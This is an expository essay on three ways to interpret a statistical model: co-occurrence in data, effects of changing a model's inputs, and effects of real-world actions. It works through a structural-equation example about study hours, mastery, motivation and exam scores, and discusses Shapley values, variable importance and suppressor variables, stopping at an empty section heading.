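# Three ways to interpret a statistical model: co-occurrence, effects of its inputs, and effects of actions in the world

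## Background: models, data and causes

The question "Does studying longer raise exam scores?" can mean three things. A teacher may want to know whether students who study longer also score higher, which is a question about co-occurrence in the data. Someone who uses a model to predict exam scores may want to know whether the predicted score rises when they enter more hours of study and change no other input. This is an input effect, a property of the model. A student planning her week wants to know whether studying more would raise her own score. This is an action effect, the consequence of changing something in the world. For the same variable and the same model, the three answers can differ in size and even in sign.

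The co-occurrence of studying and good grades can differ greatly from the effect of studying on grades. In *The Causal Effect of Studying on Academic Performance*, Stinebrickner and Stinebrickner (2007) followed 210 first-year students at Berea College in Kentucky. Among students alike in sex, race, health, entrance-exam score and intended major, an extra hour of study a day was associated with a grade average only 0.038 points higher on a four-point scale. The ideal way to measure the effect of studying would be an experiment in which two otherwise identical groups are "forced to study different amounts". Nobody ran one, but the college assigned roommates at random, and some roommates brought video games. Men with such a roommate studied 0.667 hours less a day, and their grades were 0.239 points lower. For men and women together, Stinebrickner and Stinebrickner estimated from this comparison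 that an extra hour of study a day raises the grade average by 0.360 points, more than nine times the 0.038-point difference.

The larger estimate is imprecise, and it is valid only if the games lowered grades solely by cutting study time. The economists checked class attendance, sleep and study conditions and found no sign that the games affected grades through any of them. They think the gap arises because students work harder in semesters that go badly, so long hours are partly a sign that a student is struggling.

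### Models, predictions and averages

A statistical model, in the sense used here, is a function fitted to data. It takes the values of some variables, called inputs or features, and returns a number, the prediction. Cho (2024), in *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning*, describes the fitting in two steps. Someone collects examples from an unknown data-generating process, meaning the mechanisms in the world that produced the data, and an algorithm then adjusts the function's parameters until it predicts those examples well. A very simple model of exam scores is

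predicted score = a + b × hours,

where the algorithm chooses a and b. A neural network has vastly more parameters, but it too is a function from inputs to a prediction.

The outcome, Y, is what the model's builders want to predict, which here is the score the student actually gets. The prediction, Ŷ, is the function's output. Entering 20 hours into the model when the student's record shows 10 can change Ŷ, but it doesn't change Y.

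The conditional average links the two. Written E[Y | X = x], it is the average of the outcome Y among the cases whose X equals x. (E stands for "expectation", the long-run average.) In a large dataset, one can compute it almost by hand. Vansteenberghe (2026), in *Quantitative methods in finance*, sorts 15,494 women into 20 groups by height and takes the mean weight of each group. The 20 means lie within 1.4 kilograms of a straight line that rises by 0.737 kilograms per centimetre of height.

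Training a model in the usual way pushes its output toward this conditional average, whether or not its builders had that in mind. Suppose three students all studied ten hours and scored 60, 70 and 80. A model that sees only the hours must return the same number for all three. If it returns their average, 70, the squared errors are 100, 0 and 100, a total of 200. If it returns 75, the total is 275. The average always gives the smallest total, because the mean squared error of any guess is the variance of the scores plus the squared distance between the guess and their average. *cc-Shapley* (2026), a paper on measuring the importance of features, states the general result that, among all possible functions of the inputs, the conditional average of the outcome given those inputs has the smallest expected squared error. Chernozhukov, Hansen and colleagues (2024) call it the best predictor in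 *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI*. A real model, with limited data and a limited choice of functions, only approximates it.

A conditional average compares different cases. As Vansteenberghe notes, "one centimetre taller" compares two women whose heights differ by a centimetre, and does not describe one woman who grows. The 0.737 kilograms is an average difference in weight between women in the population. We cannot tell from the heights and weights alone whether a woman who grew a centimetre would gain that much.

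### Causal graphs and structural equations

More data of the same kind would not settle a causal question. Pearl (2009) points out in *Causal inference in statistics* that the joint distribution of symptoms and diseases (the full record of how often each combination occurs) does not show whether curing the symptoms would cure the disease. Cho makes a related point with two invented processes that have the same distribution of the output given the input, even though the input acts through two intermediate variables in one process and only one in the other. A causal conclusion therefore needs a causal assumption from outside the data, and a causal graph is a way of writing such assumptions down.

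A causal graph is a diagram with one node for each variable and arrows from causes to their direct effects. An effect is direct if it does not pass through another variable in the diagram, so an arrow from study to score represents any influence of study on score that bypasses the other variables shown. The graphs used here contain no loops, so no variable is a cause of itself. Pearl stresses that leaving out an arrow is a stronger assumption than drawing one, because a missing arrow rules out any direct effect, while an arrow only allows for an effect of unspecified strength.

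A confounder is a common cause of two variables, which makes them correlated even if neither affects the other. Chernozhukov and colleagues illustrate the problem with 9,212 toy cars on sale at Amazon. A 1 per cent higher price was associated with a change in sales (inferred from Amazon's sales rank) of between −0.008 and +0.050 per cent, as though buyers hardly cared about price. But a famous brand or a television character on the box can raise both the price and sales. After they adjusted for product features, including the text of the product pages, the range became −0.21 to −0.13 per cent. This estimate still depends on the assumption that the adjustment captured all the relevant common causes.

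A mediator is a variable through which a cause acts on its effect. Price is a mediator in another example from the same textbook, where a household's characteristics affect how much petrol it buys partly through the price it faces, which varies by region. Statistical association alone does not distinguish mediators from confounders, because both are associated with the cause and the effect. They differ in the direction of the arrow that connects them to the cause, which points towards a mediator and away from a confounder.

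Structural equations add numbers to the graph. Each variable has its own equation, with the variable on the left and its direct causes on the right, plus a noise term for everything else that affects it. The equals sign means assignment, so the values on the right produce the value on the left. Cho gives the example of a book pushed across a desk. The force of the push and the friction of the desk determine where the book ends up, but moving the book by other means does not change the force of the push.

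Rearranging an equation by ordinary algebra loses this direction. Zhao and Hastie (2019) illustrate the problem in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* with an example close to the one used here. Suppose that hours of study determine a student's grade, apart from independent noise. The structural equation then implies that one more hour of study raises the grade by a certain amount on average, whether the student chooses it or her parents insist on it. A teacher can also run the regression the other way round and estimate the hours from the grade. This reversed equation describes the same data, and it may predict well and be useful to the teacher. But it is not structural, because adding a few points to the grade does not change the hours already spent studying.

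The noise terms in structural equations also differ from the leftover errors of a regression, which are uncorrelated with the inputs because of how the line is fitted. The noise terms stand for real factors, such as illness or an unlucky choice of exam questions, and the assumption that these factors are independent of the other causes could be false.

### The study-hours example

The example that serves from here on has four variables. Z is a student's motivation, X the hours of study, M the mastery of the material and Y the exam score. All four are in units of deviation from the average, so X = 0 means average hours, X = 1 means one unit above average, and a negative value means below average. This removes the constants from the equations and changes nothing else. Motivation has mean 0 and variance 1, variance being the average squared distance from the mean. The other three variables follow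 structural equations:

- X = Z + noise
- M = X + noise
- Y = −X + 2M + 3Z + noise

Each equation has its own noise term with mean 0 and variance 1, independent of the other noise terms and of Z. Z and the noise terms are normally distributed, so every conditional average in the example is a straight line.

The graph has study hours on the left, mastery in the middle and the exam score on the right, with motivation above them. Arrows run along the bottom from hours to mastery and from mastery to the score. Another arrow goes directly from hours to the score. Two more arrows go from motivation, one to hours and one to the score.

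| Arrow | Number | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Z → X | +1 | More motivated students study longer. |
| X → M | +1 | Studying builds mastery. |
| M → Y | +2 | Mastery earns marks. |
| X → Y | −1 | Long hours cause tiredness, which costs marks. |
| Z → Y | +3 | Motivation earns marks apart from study time, for instance through effort in the exam room. |

Motivation is thus a confounder of hours and score, and mastery is a mediator between them. Motivation and mastery are the only pair of variables without an arrow between them. Omitting that arrow assumes that motivation improves mastery only by getting students to study longer. One could reasonably dispute this for real students, who may also concentrate better when they care about the subject.

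The numbers are invented, but there is some evidence for the minus sign in front of X. The review *Evidence on Sleep and Academic Achievement in First-Year University Students* reports that sleeping less than seven hours a night is associated with worse academic performance, especially below six hours. Most of this evidence shows only co-occurrence, and it is relevant to the example only to the extent that long hours of study reduce sleep.

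The equations produce data one student at a time. For example, a student whose motivation is one unit above average has Z = 1. The noise in her hours is 0.5, perhaps because she has no job that term, so X = 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The noise in her mastery is −0.5, because the textbook is poor, so M = 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. The noise in her score is 0, so Y = −1.5 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 1 = 3.5. Repeating this for thousands of students with new draws of Z and the noises gives a dataset. An analyst who receives only that dataset sees the four columns of numbers but not the equations that produced them.

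### Finding a value and setting it

In such a dataset, the average score among students with X = 2 is E[Y | X = 2]. If someone instead made every student study two units more than the average, whatever their motivation, the average score would be E[Y | do(X = 2)], where do(X = 2) is Pearl's notation for setting X to 2.

The operation do(X = 2) replaces the equation X = Z + noise with X = 2 and leaves the equations for M and Y unchanged. Mastery and score then follow from the new value of X. This is legitimate only because each structural equation describes a separate mechanism, which keeps working when someone interferes with another one. On the graph, the operation erases every arrow that points into X. In the study-hours graph, it removes the arrow from motivation to hours and leaves the other four. *Causality without potential outcomes and the dynamic approach* (2019) compares the result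 to a randomized experiment, in which no other factor influences who receives the treatment.

Pearl proves that finding X = x and setting X = x give the same average Y in a simple chain, where X affects Y and all the background factors are independent of one another. The averages differ in the study-hours example because motivation affects both hours and score. Students found at X = 2 study two units more than the average. Their hours are the sum of motivation and noise, which have equal variance, so on average motivation supplies half of the surplus and E[Z | X = 2] = 1. Making everyone study two units more than the average doesn't change their motivation, so E[Z | do(X = 2)] = 0. The students study the same hours in both cases, but those found at X = 2 score three marks higher on average, because their extra unit of motivation also affects the score directly, through the arrow Z → Y.

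## The three levels defined and computed

The averages E[Y | X = x] and E[Y | do(X = x)] are enough to define co-occurrence and action effects. Defining an input effect also requires a fitted model, which the example does not have yet.

### Three formulas

Let one unit of X be one hour, and let f(x, m, z) be the number that a fitted model returns when someone enters x hours, mastery m and motivation z. The three quantities are:

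- Co-occurrence: E[Y | X = x + 1] − E[Y | X = x]
- Input effect: f(x + 1, m, z) − f(x, m, z)
- Action effect: E[Y | do(X = x + 1)] − E[Y | do(X = x)]

Co-occurrence compares two groups of students whose hours happen to differ by one. The action effect compares the same students if everybody studied x hours and if everybody studied x + 1. The input effect compares two values of one function rather than students, and the user can choose any m and z, including a combination that no student has.

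The three levels also differ in what an analyst needs to compute them. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2022) point out in *Variable importance without impossible data* that an analyst can compute a change in f directly by running f on a computer, but ordinarily has to gather data from the world to learn the average outcome for given inputs. Finding the effect of an action also requires an experiment or causal assumptions.

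Every relation in the study-hours example is a straight line, so each difference is the same at every x, and one slope describes each level. Many machine-learning models are curved. For these, *Variable importance and explainable AI* (Owen, 2022) lists four choices in measuring an input's effect: what value to start from, what to change it to, what values to hold the other inputs at, and how to combine the resulting changes. The values of the other inputs don't matter when the prediction is a sum of separate terms, one for each input, as in all the study-hours models.

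### One more hour of study

To find the co-occurrence, take the equation for the score, Y = −X + 2M + 3Z + noise, and average each term over the students who study x hours. The term −X is −x. Mastery averages x among these students, because M = X + noise, so 2M averages 2x. Motivation supplies half of any surplus in hours, so Z averages x/2 and 3Z averages 3·x/2. Together,

E[Y | X = x] = −x + 2x + 3·x/2 = x + 3·x/2 = 2.5x.

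Students who study an hour more score 2.5 marks more on average, and 1.5 of those marks reflect their greater motivation.

For the input effect, suppose an analyst trains a model on X, M and Z, with enough data and a suitable form for f to reach the conditional average of the score given all three. The noise in the score is independent of the inputs and averages zero, so

f(x, m, z) = −x + 2m + 3z.

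Adding an hour and leaving the other two entries unchanged lowers the prediction by 1. For example, the student with X = 1.5, M = 1 and Z = 1 has a prediction of 3.5, which falls to 2.5 if the analyst enters 2.5 hours for her. This decrease is accurate. In this example, an extra hour of study that doesn't improve a student's mastery of the material only makes her more tired, and such students score one mark less on average.

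For the action effect, recall that setting everyone's hours to x leaves average motivation at zero. Mastery still follows hours and averages x, so

E[Y | do(X = x)] = −x + 2x + 3·0 = x.

If everyone studies one more hour, the average score rises by 1 mark, because the extra mastery adds 2 marks and the tiredness subtracts 1.

The answers +2.5, −1 and +1 are computed from the equations, so they contain no sampling error, and a larger dataset would not bring them closer together. Statisticians would call them three estimands, meaning exact quantities that would each answer a question if computed without error.

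### The same input in four models

Few schools record motivation, and a good test of mastery is expensive, so an analyst might have to train the model on fewer inputs. How the number in front of X changes depends on how hours correlate with the missing variables.

Suppose motivation (Z) is missing, leaving hours (X) and mastery (M) as inputs. The model's best substitute for Z is then X/2. Mastery doesn't improve on this because motivation affects mastery only through hours, which is already an input. Replacing 3Z with 1.5X changes the coefficient of X from −1 to 0.5. If mastery is missing instead, the best substitute for M is X, so 2M becomes 2X and the coefficient of X becomes 1. If both are missing, the coefficient of X becomes −1 + 2 + 1.5 = 2.5.

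| Inputs | Fitted model | Input effect of an hour | Co-occurrence | Action effect | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2.5X | +2.5 | +2.5 | +1 | 9.5 |
| X, M | 0.5X + 2M | +0.5 | +2.5 | +1 | 5.5 |
| X, Z | X + 3Z | +1 | +2.5 | +1 | 5 |
| X, M, Z | −X + 2M + 3Z | −1 | +2.5 | +1 | 1 |

The co-occurrence and the action effect stay the same down the table because f appears in neither formula. Both are facts about the students, so removing an input from the model does not change them. The input effect depends on the model, so "the effect of hours on the predicted score" has no definite value until someone specifies the model and its inputs.

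The last column gives the average squared gap between prediction and score. Predicting the average score for everybody would give 22. The most accurate model has an input effect of −1, opposite in sign to the action effect. The two models with middling accuracy have nearly equal errors, but the input effect is half the action effect in one and equal to it in the other. An analyst who chose the most accurate model and treated its input effect as the action effect would tell students to study less.

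In the table, the input effect of the model with hours alone must equal the co-occurrence because that model is the conditional average E[Y | X = x]. The model with hours and motivation gives the action effect because it includes the confounder and leaves out the mediator.

### Importance to the model, to accuracy and to the outcome

Statisticians have drawn a similar distinction about what makes a variable important. Zhao and Hastie credit Jiang and Owen (2002) with observing that "important" has at least three meanings. A variable can be important because changing it has a large effect on the fitted function, because it contributes to predictive accuracy, or because intervening on it would change the outcome. In Zhao and Hastie's view, only the third, causal meaning is about science, which they define as learning how nature produces the outcome, and the other two are about prediction.

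In his version of the list, Owen calls the impact on the fitted function "mechanical" and uses it to explain predictions. Mase and colleagues give as a reason that an algorithm may rely heavily on a predictor known to have no causal effect. An analyst would want to know this, but neither the variable's causal importance nor its contribution to accuracy would reveal it. In *Quasi-regression with shrinkage*, Jiang and Owen (2003) analysed a black-box function from machine learning and found that one variable, acting alone, accounted for more than half of the function's variance. This result is mechanical because it describes the function itself, and it would hold even if the function predicted badly.

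Mechanical importance corresponds to the input effect and causal importance to the action effect, but contribution to accuracy differs from co-occurrence. If the analyst removes hours from the three-input model and retrains it, the best remaining model is 1.5M + 2.5Z, and its mean squared error is 1.5 instead of 1. Hours therefore add little to accuracy once mastery and motivation are available, although the co-occurrence of hours and score does not change. Contribution to accuracy also does not indicate whether an association is positive or negative, since the error could rise by 0.5 in either case.

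Even this meaning covers more than one quantity. Owen describes omitting the variable. Zhao and Hastie cite Leo Breiman's method of shuffling the variable's values among the cases and measuring how much worse the predictions become. Shuffling hours among the students, without retraining, raises the error of the three-input model from 1 to 5, an increase eight times as large as that from retraining without hours. A retrained model can recover part of the information about hours from mastery and motivation, whereas shuffling makes the original model use one student's hours to predict another's result.

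### Effects on the outcome or on the prediction

In Jiang and Owen's list, as Zhao and Hastie and Owen report it, causal importance concerns the outcome Y. Basu (2020), in *On Shapley Credit Allocation for Interpretability*, also divides interpretations into three categories, but all three concern the prediction Ŷ. For a single variable, they are:

- Observational: E[Ŷ | X = x] − E[Ŷ]
- Model-specific: the average prediction when someone enters x for every case (known as partial dependence), minus E[Ŷ]
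- Causal: E[Ŷ | do(X = x)] − E[Ŷ]

Basu uses these quantities, and their counterparts for groups of variables, to compute Shapley values, which divide the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the inputs. The categories can be understood without Shapley values.

In one of Basu's examples, a person's genotype affects whether they smoke, smoking causes lung cancer, and lung cancer causes chest pain. Suppose a model predicts lung cancer from smoking alone. People whose genotype makes smoking more likely have higher predictions on average, as do people with chest pain, so both variables have a nonzero observational interpretation. Their model-specific interpretation is zero because the model uses neither as an input. Only genotype has a nonzero causal interpretation, because changing it would change how many people smoke, and therefore the predictions, while relieving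 chest pain would change neither.

Basu illustrates the difference between the model-specific and the causal category with the questions "Why did my model predict a person has lung cancer?" and "What caused my model to predict a person has lung cancer?" The wording is so similar that a reader could take them for the same question. The formulas make the difference much clearer.

A numerical example in the same paper gives all three quantities. The model predicts shortness of breath for people who smoke and have cancer, and for nobody else. It makes this prediction for about 1.0 per cent of the population. Adding that average back to Basu's figures gives the share of people for whom the model predicts shortness of breath in each situation:

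| Variable | Among people found with it | If someone enters it for everyone | If everyone had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | 3.2% | 1.2% | 3.2% |
| Cancer | 82% | 30% | 30% |
| Positive X-ray | 4.2% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Among people with cancer, the model predicts shortness of breath only for the 82 per cent who smoke. Entering "cancer" for the whole population makes the prediction positive for every smoker, which is 30 per cent of people. Actually giving everyone cancer would have the same result, because cancer does not change who smokes. For smoking, the results differ. Entering "smoker" for everyone makes the prediction positive only for the 1.2 per cent who already have cancer, but if everyone actually smoked, 3.2 per cent would have cancer and so get a positive prediction. A positive X-ray is associated with cancer and therefore with the prediction, but neither entering nor causing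 one changes what the model predicts.

An action can affect the outcome and the prediction differently. If the model in the genotype example used genotype and chest pain, a painkiller would lower a patient's predicted risk without changing the cancer. Basu acknowledges that a variable can matter for a model's output but be irrelevant to the outcome. In the study-hours example, an extra hour of study raises the exam score by 1 mark on average, but raises the prediction of the model that uses only hours by 2.5 marks.

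At the level of co-occurrence, the choice between Y and Ŷ makes no difference in this example. Among students who study an hour more, the average score is 2.5 higher, and so is the average prediction in all four models. In the three-input model, the 2.5 is the sum of −1 for the hour itself, +2 for the mastery that goes with it and +1.5 for the motivation. The disagreement over Y and Ŷ therefore affects only the action effect here, so the term "action effect" needs to specify which one is meant. Unless otherwise specified, the action effects in this section are effects on the outcome.

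Duey (2022), in *Revisiting Shapley Values*, a master's thesis at the University of Pennsylvania, divides explanations into two levels and notes that Basu's division is similar. Model-level explanations treat the model as a system with inputs and an output. World-level explanations also take account of relationships in the world. Duey then splits each level by the type of question. The world level includes both co-occurrence, as an associative question, and action effects, as an interventional question, so Basu's distinction between observational and causal interpretations is a distinction within Duey's world level.

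World-level explanations in this sense explain a model's prediction. The thesis chapter *Discussion* separates them from explanations of the world itself, which require the structural equations of the process that the model was meant to predict. The chapter adds that anyone who had these equations might not need a machine-learning model. Duey thus recognises both kinds of action effect, although the two-way division includes only one.

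### Which variables stay fixed

Zhao and Hastie describe causal importance as the change in Y when someone changes one variable "with the other variables fixed". By this description, the causal importance of study hours is −1. Suppose a student studies an extra hour but someone keeps her mastery from rising, perhaps by giving her pages she already knows by heart. The extra hour then affects her score only through the direct arrow from hours to score, and she loses a mark. This direct effect equals the input effect in the three-input model, but it is a change in a real exam score.

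Later in the same paper, Zhao and Hastie use the formula E[Y | do(X = x)], which lets mastery change with hours and gives +1. Both of Owen's versions of the list refer only to a causal effect on Y and don't require other variables to stay fixed. Holding them fixed is harmless when none of them is an effect of the variable that changes. In the study-hours example, fixing motivation doesn't change the average effect, because studying doesn't affect motivation, but fixing mastery reverses the sign. The phrase "all else being equal" doesn't specify which of these variables is held fixed.

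Basu includes the effects that changing one input has on the others, which is why smoking's causal figure in the table is larger than its model-specific one. Duey does the same in the chapter *Shapley Explanations*, where a model predicts the risk of default on a loan from its size, the applicant's income and the balance of a savings account. An applicant may ask what would happen if she resubmitted the form with a higher stated income, or if she actually increased her income. Resubmitting the form would leave the savings entry unchanged. If she always deposits a fixed percentage of what she earns, increasing her income would also raise her savings, and the prediction would respond to both changes.

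An action effect includes both the direct and the indirect effect, so the chapter oversimplifies when it matches direct effects with model-level explanations and indirect effects with world-level ones. In the three-input model, an extra hour of actual study changes the prediction by −1 directly and by +2 through mastery. The world-level effect is their sum, +1, and reporting only the indirect effect would overstate the student's predicted gain as two marks.

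We define the action effect as the total effect, so mediators can change in response to the action. Asking about the direct effect is also legitimate, but anyone who does should state which variables are held fixed.

### Comparison with Pearl's ladder

The three levels could easily be confused with the three steps of Pearl's ladder of causality, which are association, intervention and counterfactuals. According to Duey's chapter *Background*, associative questions need only observational data, while questions about interventions need a randomised trial or assumptions about what causes what. Counterfactual questions ask what would have happened to the same case under a different action, and they require the functional equations.

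Owen uses the cholesterol drug Lipitor to illustrate the step from intervention to counterfactual. The interventional question is whether taking Lipitor increases the chance of type II diabetes, which is about the effects of a cause. Whether Juanita got diabetes because of Lipitor is a counterfactual question, about the cause of an effect that has already occurred. A trial can answer the first question without answering the second.

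Suppose the student with X = 1.5, M = 1, Z = 1 and Y = 3.5 asks after the exam what she would have scored with two more hours of study. Her mastery would still have been half a unit below her hours because of the poor textbook, so with X = 3.5 she would have had M = 3 and scored −3.5 + 2 × 3 + 3 = 5.5. If everyone studied 3.5 hours above the average, the average score would be 3.5. Her score would be higher because the calculation keeps her motivation, which adds three marks relative to the average, and her textbook, which takes away one. Since the equations contain no interactions, two more hours would have added two marks for every student, but in other examples the gain could vary from person to person.

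Karim, Mishra and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Learning Interpretability*, use the ladder as a list of levels of interpretability. They assign p(y | x) to the statistical level and p(y | do(x), z) to the interventional level, and add a counterfactual level above these. Their examples of interventions include taking aspirin for a headache and banning cigarettes. They classify questions about a trained classifier in the same way. They treat the sensitivity of its output to a feature as association, and the change in output when someone forces a feature to take a value absent from the data as causal intervention.

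Both of these can be questions about input effects, and the ladder places them on different rungs. Karim and colleagues also propose to answer the question about forced values with a causal graph and expert knowledge. A question about banning cigarettes needs both. A question about the classifier's output needs neither, since one can enter the forced value and read off the result. (Whether the output is any good at a value far from the data is another matter.)

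The ladder sorts questions by type but does not specify which system they are about. Entering a different value is an intervention, as Duey's analysis makes explicit, but it is an intervention on the model. In the model's graph, an arrow runs from each input to the prediction and no arrows connect the inputs, because typing a new number into one field leaves the others unchanged. Studying longer is an intervention on the student, whose hours affect her mastery. Input effects and action effects are therefore on the same rung of the ladder, but the operation do(X = x) applies to a different graph for each.

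This may also explain some conflicting descriptions of the tools. *Counterfactual explanability of black-box prediction models* (Gao and Zhao, 2025) calls most existing tools for explaining models associational rather than causal. Mase and colleagues write that most methods for measuring a variable's importance in a black-box model change some of the inputs and record how the predictions respond. That procedure is an experiment on the model, but it may not identify causal effects outside the model.

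The order of the rungs does not carry over either. On Pearl's ladder, each step up requires more knowledge, but computing an input effect requires only access to the model. In one respect this is less than co-occurrence requires, since a person with the formula −x + 2m + 3z can find the −1 without data on any students. As Duey points out, the model alone is also enough to answer counterfactual questions about its own output, because its equation is fully known and has no noise term. If the analyst enters two more hours for the student above, the prediction drops from 3.5 to 1.5, and the answer is the same whether the analyst asks before or after the original prediction. To learn that her actual score would have been 5.5, the analyst also needs the equations for mastery and score, and probing the model cannot reveal the equation for mastery.

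## Co-occurrence: what goes with what in the data

If a school knows only that each extra hour of study goes with 2.5 more marks on average, it can forecast that students who study two hours more than average will score about five marks above the average mark. The school doesn't need to know why marks go with hours, but the new students must come from the same population as the students in the data.

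*On the uses and abuses of regression models* (Carlin and Moreno-Betancur, 2023) divides research questions into descriptive, predictive and causal ones. An association can answer the first two kinds. The paper's descriptive example is a study of 180 children with urinary tract infections, in which infected kidneys were on average 4.1 millimetres longer than uninfected kidneys at the same age. Its predictive example covers 282 cases of a bowel blockage that doctors treat by pumping in air. The odds of success were about ten to one for well-hydrated children with recent symptoms and no other warning signs, and about 1.3 to one for otherwise similar children with 5 per cent dehydration. A surgeon can use these odds to identify children for whom the treatment will probably fail. The odds do not show whether giving a child fluids first would help, because dehydration may only be a sign of a more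 serious blockage.

An association can also show that one variable is a proxy, or stand-in, for another. Suppose the library in the study-hours example logs how long each student's card is in the building, and the log equals the true hours of study plus independent noise with variance 1. Students whose log is an hour higher score 1.67 marks more on average. But among students with the same true hours, the log and the score are unrelated, so the log predicts the score only because it tracks hours of study. A journal editor commenting on Gelman's blog post *On the uses and abuses of regression models* gives zip code as an example of a proxy for wealth, and adds that wealth is itself often a proxy for something else.

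If a variable affects the outcome only through a mediator, its association with the outcome also disappears among cases with the same value of the mediator. So when an association disappears in this way, we cannot tell from the data alone whether the variable is an indirect cause or only a proxy.

### Association among similar cases

The figure of 2.5 marks comes from comparing students who may differ in everything besides their hours. An analyst can instead compare students who are alike in some respect, and the answer depends on which respect the analyst chooses. Among equally motivated students, an extra hour goes with 1 more mark. Among students with equal mastery, it goes with 0.5 more marks, and among students equal in both, it goes with 1 fewer mark.

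These are also the coefficients of hours in the fitted models from the study-hours example. Each model predicts the average score for students with the entered values, so adding one hour changes the prediction by the average score difference between students who are an hour apart and match on the other inputs. The −1 in the three-input model is therefore both an input effect and a conditional association. A badly fitted model also has input effects, but they may not match any difference between actual students.

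Medical papers often print all the coefficients of a model in one table, as if each were the effect of its variable. Carlin and Moreno-Betancur report that Westreich and Greenland named this mistake the "Table 2 fallacy". In the three-input model, −X + 2M + 3Z, only the coefficient of mastery equals the total effect of its variable. The coefficient of motivation is 3, but one more unit of motivation raises the score by 4 marks, because it also leads to an extra hour of study, which adds a mark.

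Many studies look for "risk factors" without saying whether they mean causes or predictors. One of Carlin's early papers did this for asthma in 8,585 Tasmanian schoolchildren, analysing the child's sex, hay fever, family history and parental smoking together. Carlin (2025) now argues, in the commentary *"Identifying variables that independently predict…" is not a well-defined research task*, that this aim does not define a question. In the study-hours example, whether hours "independently predict" a higher or a lower score depends on which other variables the analyst includes.

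### The argument over "held constant"

Textbooks usually explain a coefficient as the average change in the outcome when one variable rises by a unit with the others "held constant". In *Regressions are commonly misinterpreted*, Hoaglin (2016) argues that statisticians should abandon this reading because in most datasets nobody held the other variables constant. Sometimes doing so is impossible, as when a model contains both x and x². Hoaglin prefers John Tukey's formulation, in which the coefficient describes how the outcome responds to a variable "after adjusting for simultaneous linear change in the other predictors".

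The study-hours example shows how the adjustment works. On average, a student with mastery M and motivation Z studies (M + Z)/2 hours and scores 1.5M + 2.5Z. The student with M = 1 and Z = 1 would therefore be expected to study 1 hour and score 4 marks. She studied 1.5 hours and scored 3.5, so she studied half an hour more than expected and scored half a mark less. If an analyst plots these two deviations for every student, the best-fitting line has a slope of −1, which is the coefficient of hours in the three-input model. Hoaglin's reading therefore belongs to co-occurrence, because it describes differences among the students in the dataset, none of whom changed anything.

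Hardin (2016), commenting on Hoaglin's article, calls Hoaglin's preferred wording accurate but "dull and lifeless", and defends "held constant" as "a nod toward the fitted model" and its assumptions. A researcher can calculate an input effect by changing one input to the fitted model and leaving the rest alone, even if no case in the sample has that combination of values. Hoaglin accepts that this calculation shows how the predicted value would change, but he regards it as using the model for prediction, not as interpreting the coefficient.

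Much of the disagreement thus comes from using one phrase at two levels. The remaining question is whether a calculation far from the data is useful. Such a calculation is always correct about the function, but it needs support from cases to tell us about the world, and on this point Hoaglin's warning is sound. In his data on 22 cars, weight and engine size are so closely related that cars with the same engine size differ little in weight.

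Gelman also objects to the word "change". In the blog post *Understanding regression models and regression coefficients*, he describes the coefficient of u, in a regression on u and v, as the average difference in the outcome between items that differ in u and are identical in v. He writes that a regression, in its basic form, "tells you nothing at all about change". This is also a co-occurrence reading, and the easiest to apply correctly because it mentions only comparisons between cases. He adds that exact matches on v hardly ever exist when the variables are continuous, so the coefficient is an average over smoothed comparisons and depends on assuming a straight-line relationship.

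Pearl, replying under the same post, traces the language of "response" and "holding constant" to a confusion between regression equations and structural equations. He writes the two meanings side by side, with Z here standing for all the other variables in the equation:

- Regression coefficient: E[Y | X = x + 1, Z = z] − E[Y | X = x, Z = z]
- Effect coefficient: the same difference, but with do(X = x + 1) and do(X = x) in place of X = x + 1 and X = x

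The first formula describes a co-occurrence among similar cases, and the second describes an action. If mastery is the only other variable in the study-hours example, the first gives +0.5 and the second gives −1. The 1.5-mark difference again arises because students who choose to study longer are more motivated.

Curved models need one more step, since the difference varies with the values of the other inputs. Gelman and Pardoe (2007), in *Average Predictive Comparisons for Models with Nonlinearity, Interactions, and Variance Components*, define a predictive comparison as

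[E(y | u₂, v) − E(y | u₁, v)] / (u₂ − u₁),

where u is the input of interest, v stands for all the others, and the expectations come from the fitted model. They then average it over the values of u and v in the data, giving weight to a change in u only where both of its values are plausible for the same v.

Averaging can change the result a great deal. In one of Gelman and Pardoe's invented examples, the model returns a probability that follows an S-shaped curve in v, and nearly all cases lie at the two flat ends. Changing u from 0 to 1 moves the probability by 0.03 on average, but by 0.24 at the mean of v, where there are hardly any cases. Gelman and Pardoe chose the word "comparison" because the quantity summarises the model and need not be a causal effect. It is an input effect, and the data determine which changes are counted.

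### Suppressor variables

A variable can have no association with the outcome and still have a large coefficient in the best model. Let S be a signal and D a disturbance, independent and each with mean 0 and variance 1. The outcome is the signal, Y = S. One instrument records the sum of signal and disturbance, X1 = S + D, and a second records only the disturbance, X2 = D.

X2 alone is useless for predicting Y, since the disturbance is independent of the signal. The best prediction from X1 alone is 0.5·X1, with a mean squared error of 0.5. With both inputs, the best model is X1 − X2, which equals S exactly and has no error. The coefficient of X2 is −1, the same size as that of X1. Statisticians call X2 a suppressor variable because it helps remove noise from another input.

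The −1 is a real association among cases with the same X1. When X1 = 2, for example, the signal is 2 if the disturbance is 0, and 1 if the disturbance is 1. X1 is a collider, meaning a common effect of two variables. Comparing cases with the same value of a collider can make its causes appear associated even when they are independent, which is why *cc-Shapley* describes suppression and collider bias as two sides of the same coin.

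It is harder to say what the prediction depends on. If someone changes only X2, entering a value one unit higher, the prediction falls by 1. But in the data X2 and the prediction are unrelated, because the prediction equals S. If the disturbance rises by one unit, both instruments record the increase and the prediction stays the same. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) concludes from an almost identical example that it is unclear what people mean when they say a model "uses" a feature.

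The case with S and D comes from brain imaging. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014) imagine one channel that records a brain signal plus interference from the heartbeat, and a second that records only the interference. In another of their examples, the first channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the experimental condition and the second 0.04. The best linear classifier reaches 0.92 by giving the second channel twice the weight of the first.

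This is not a problem for a device that lets a paralysed patient communicate, since only the accuracy of the decoding matters. But a surgeon who used the weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue. For linear models, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues propose replacing each weight with the covariance between that channel and the model's output. Covariance measures how far two variables vary together. In the case above it is 1 for X1 and 0 for X2, so the new values describe co-occurrence rather than the function.

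### Explanation methods and suppressors

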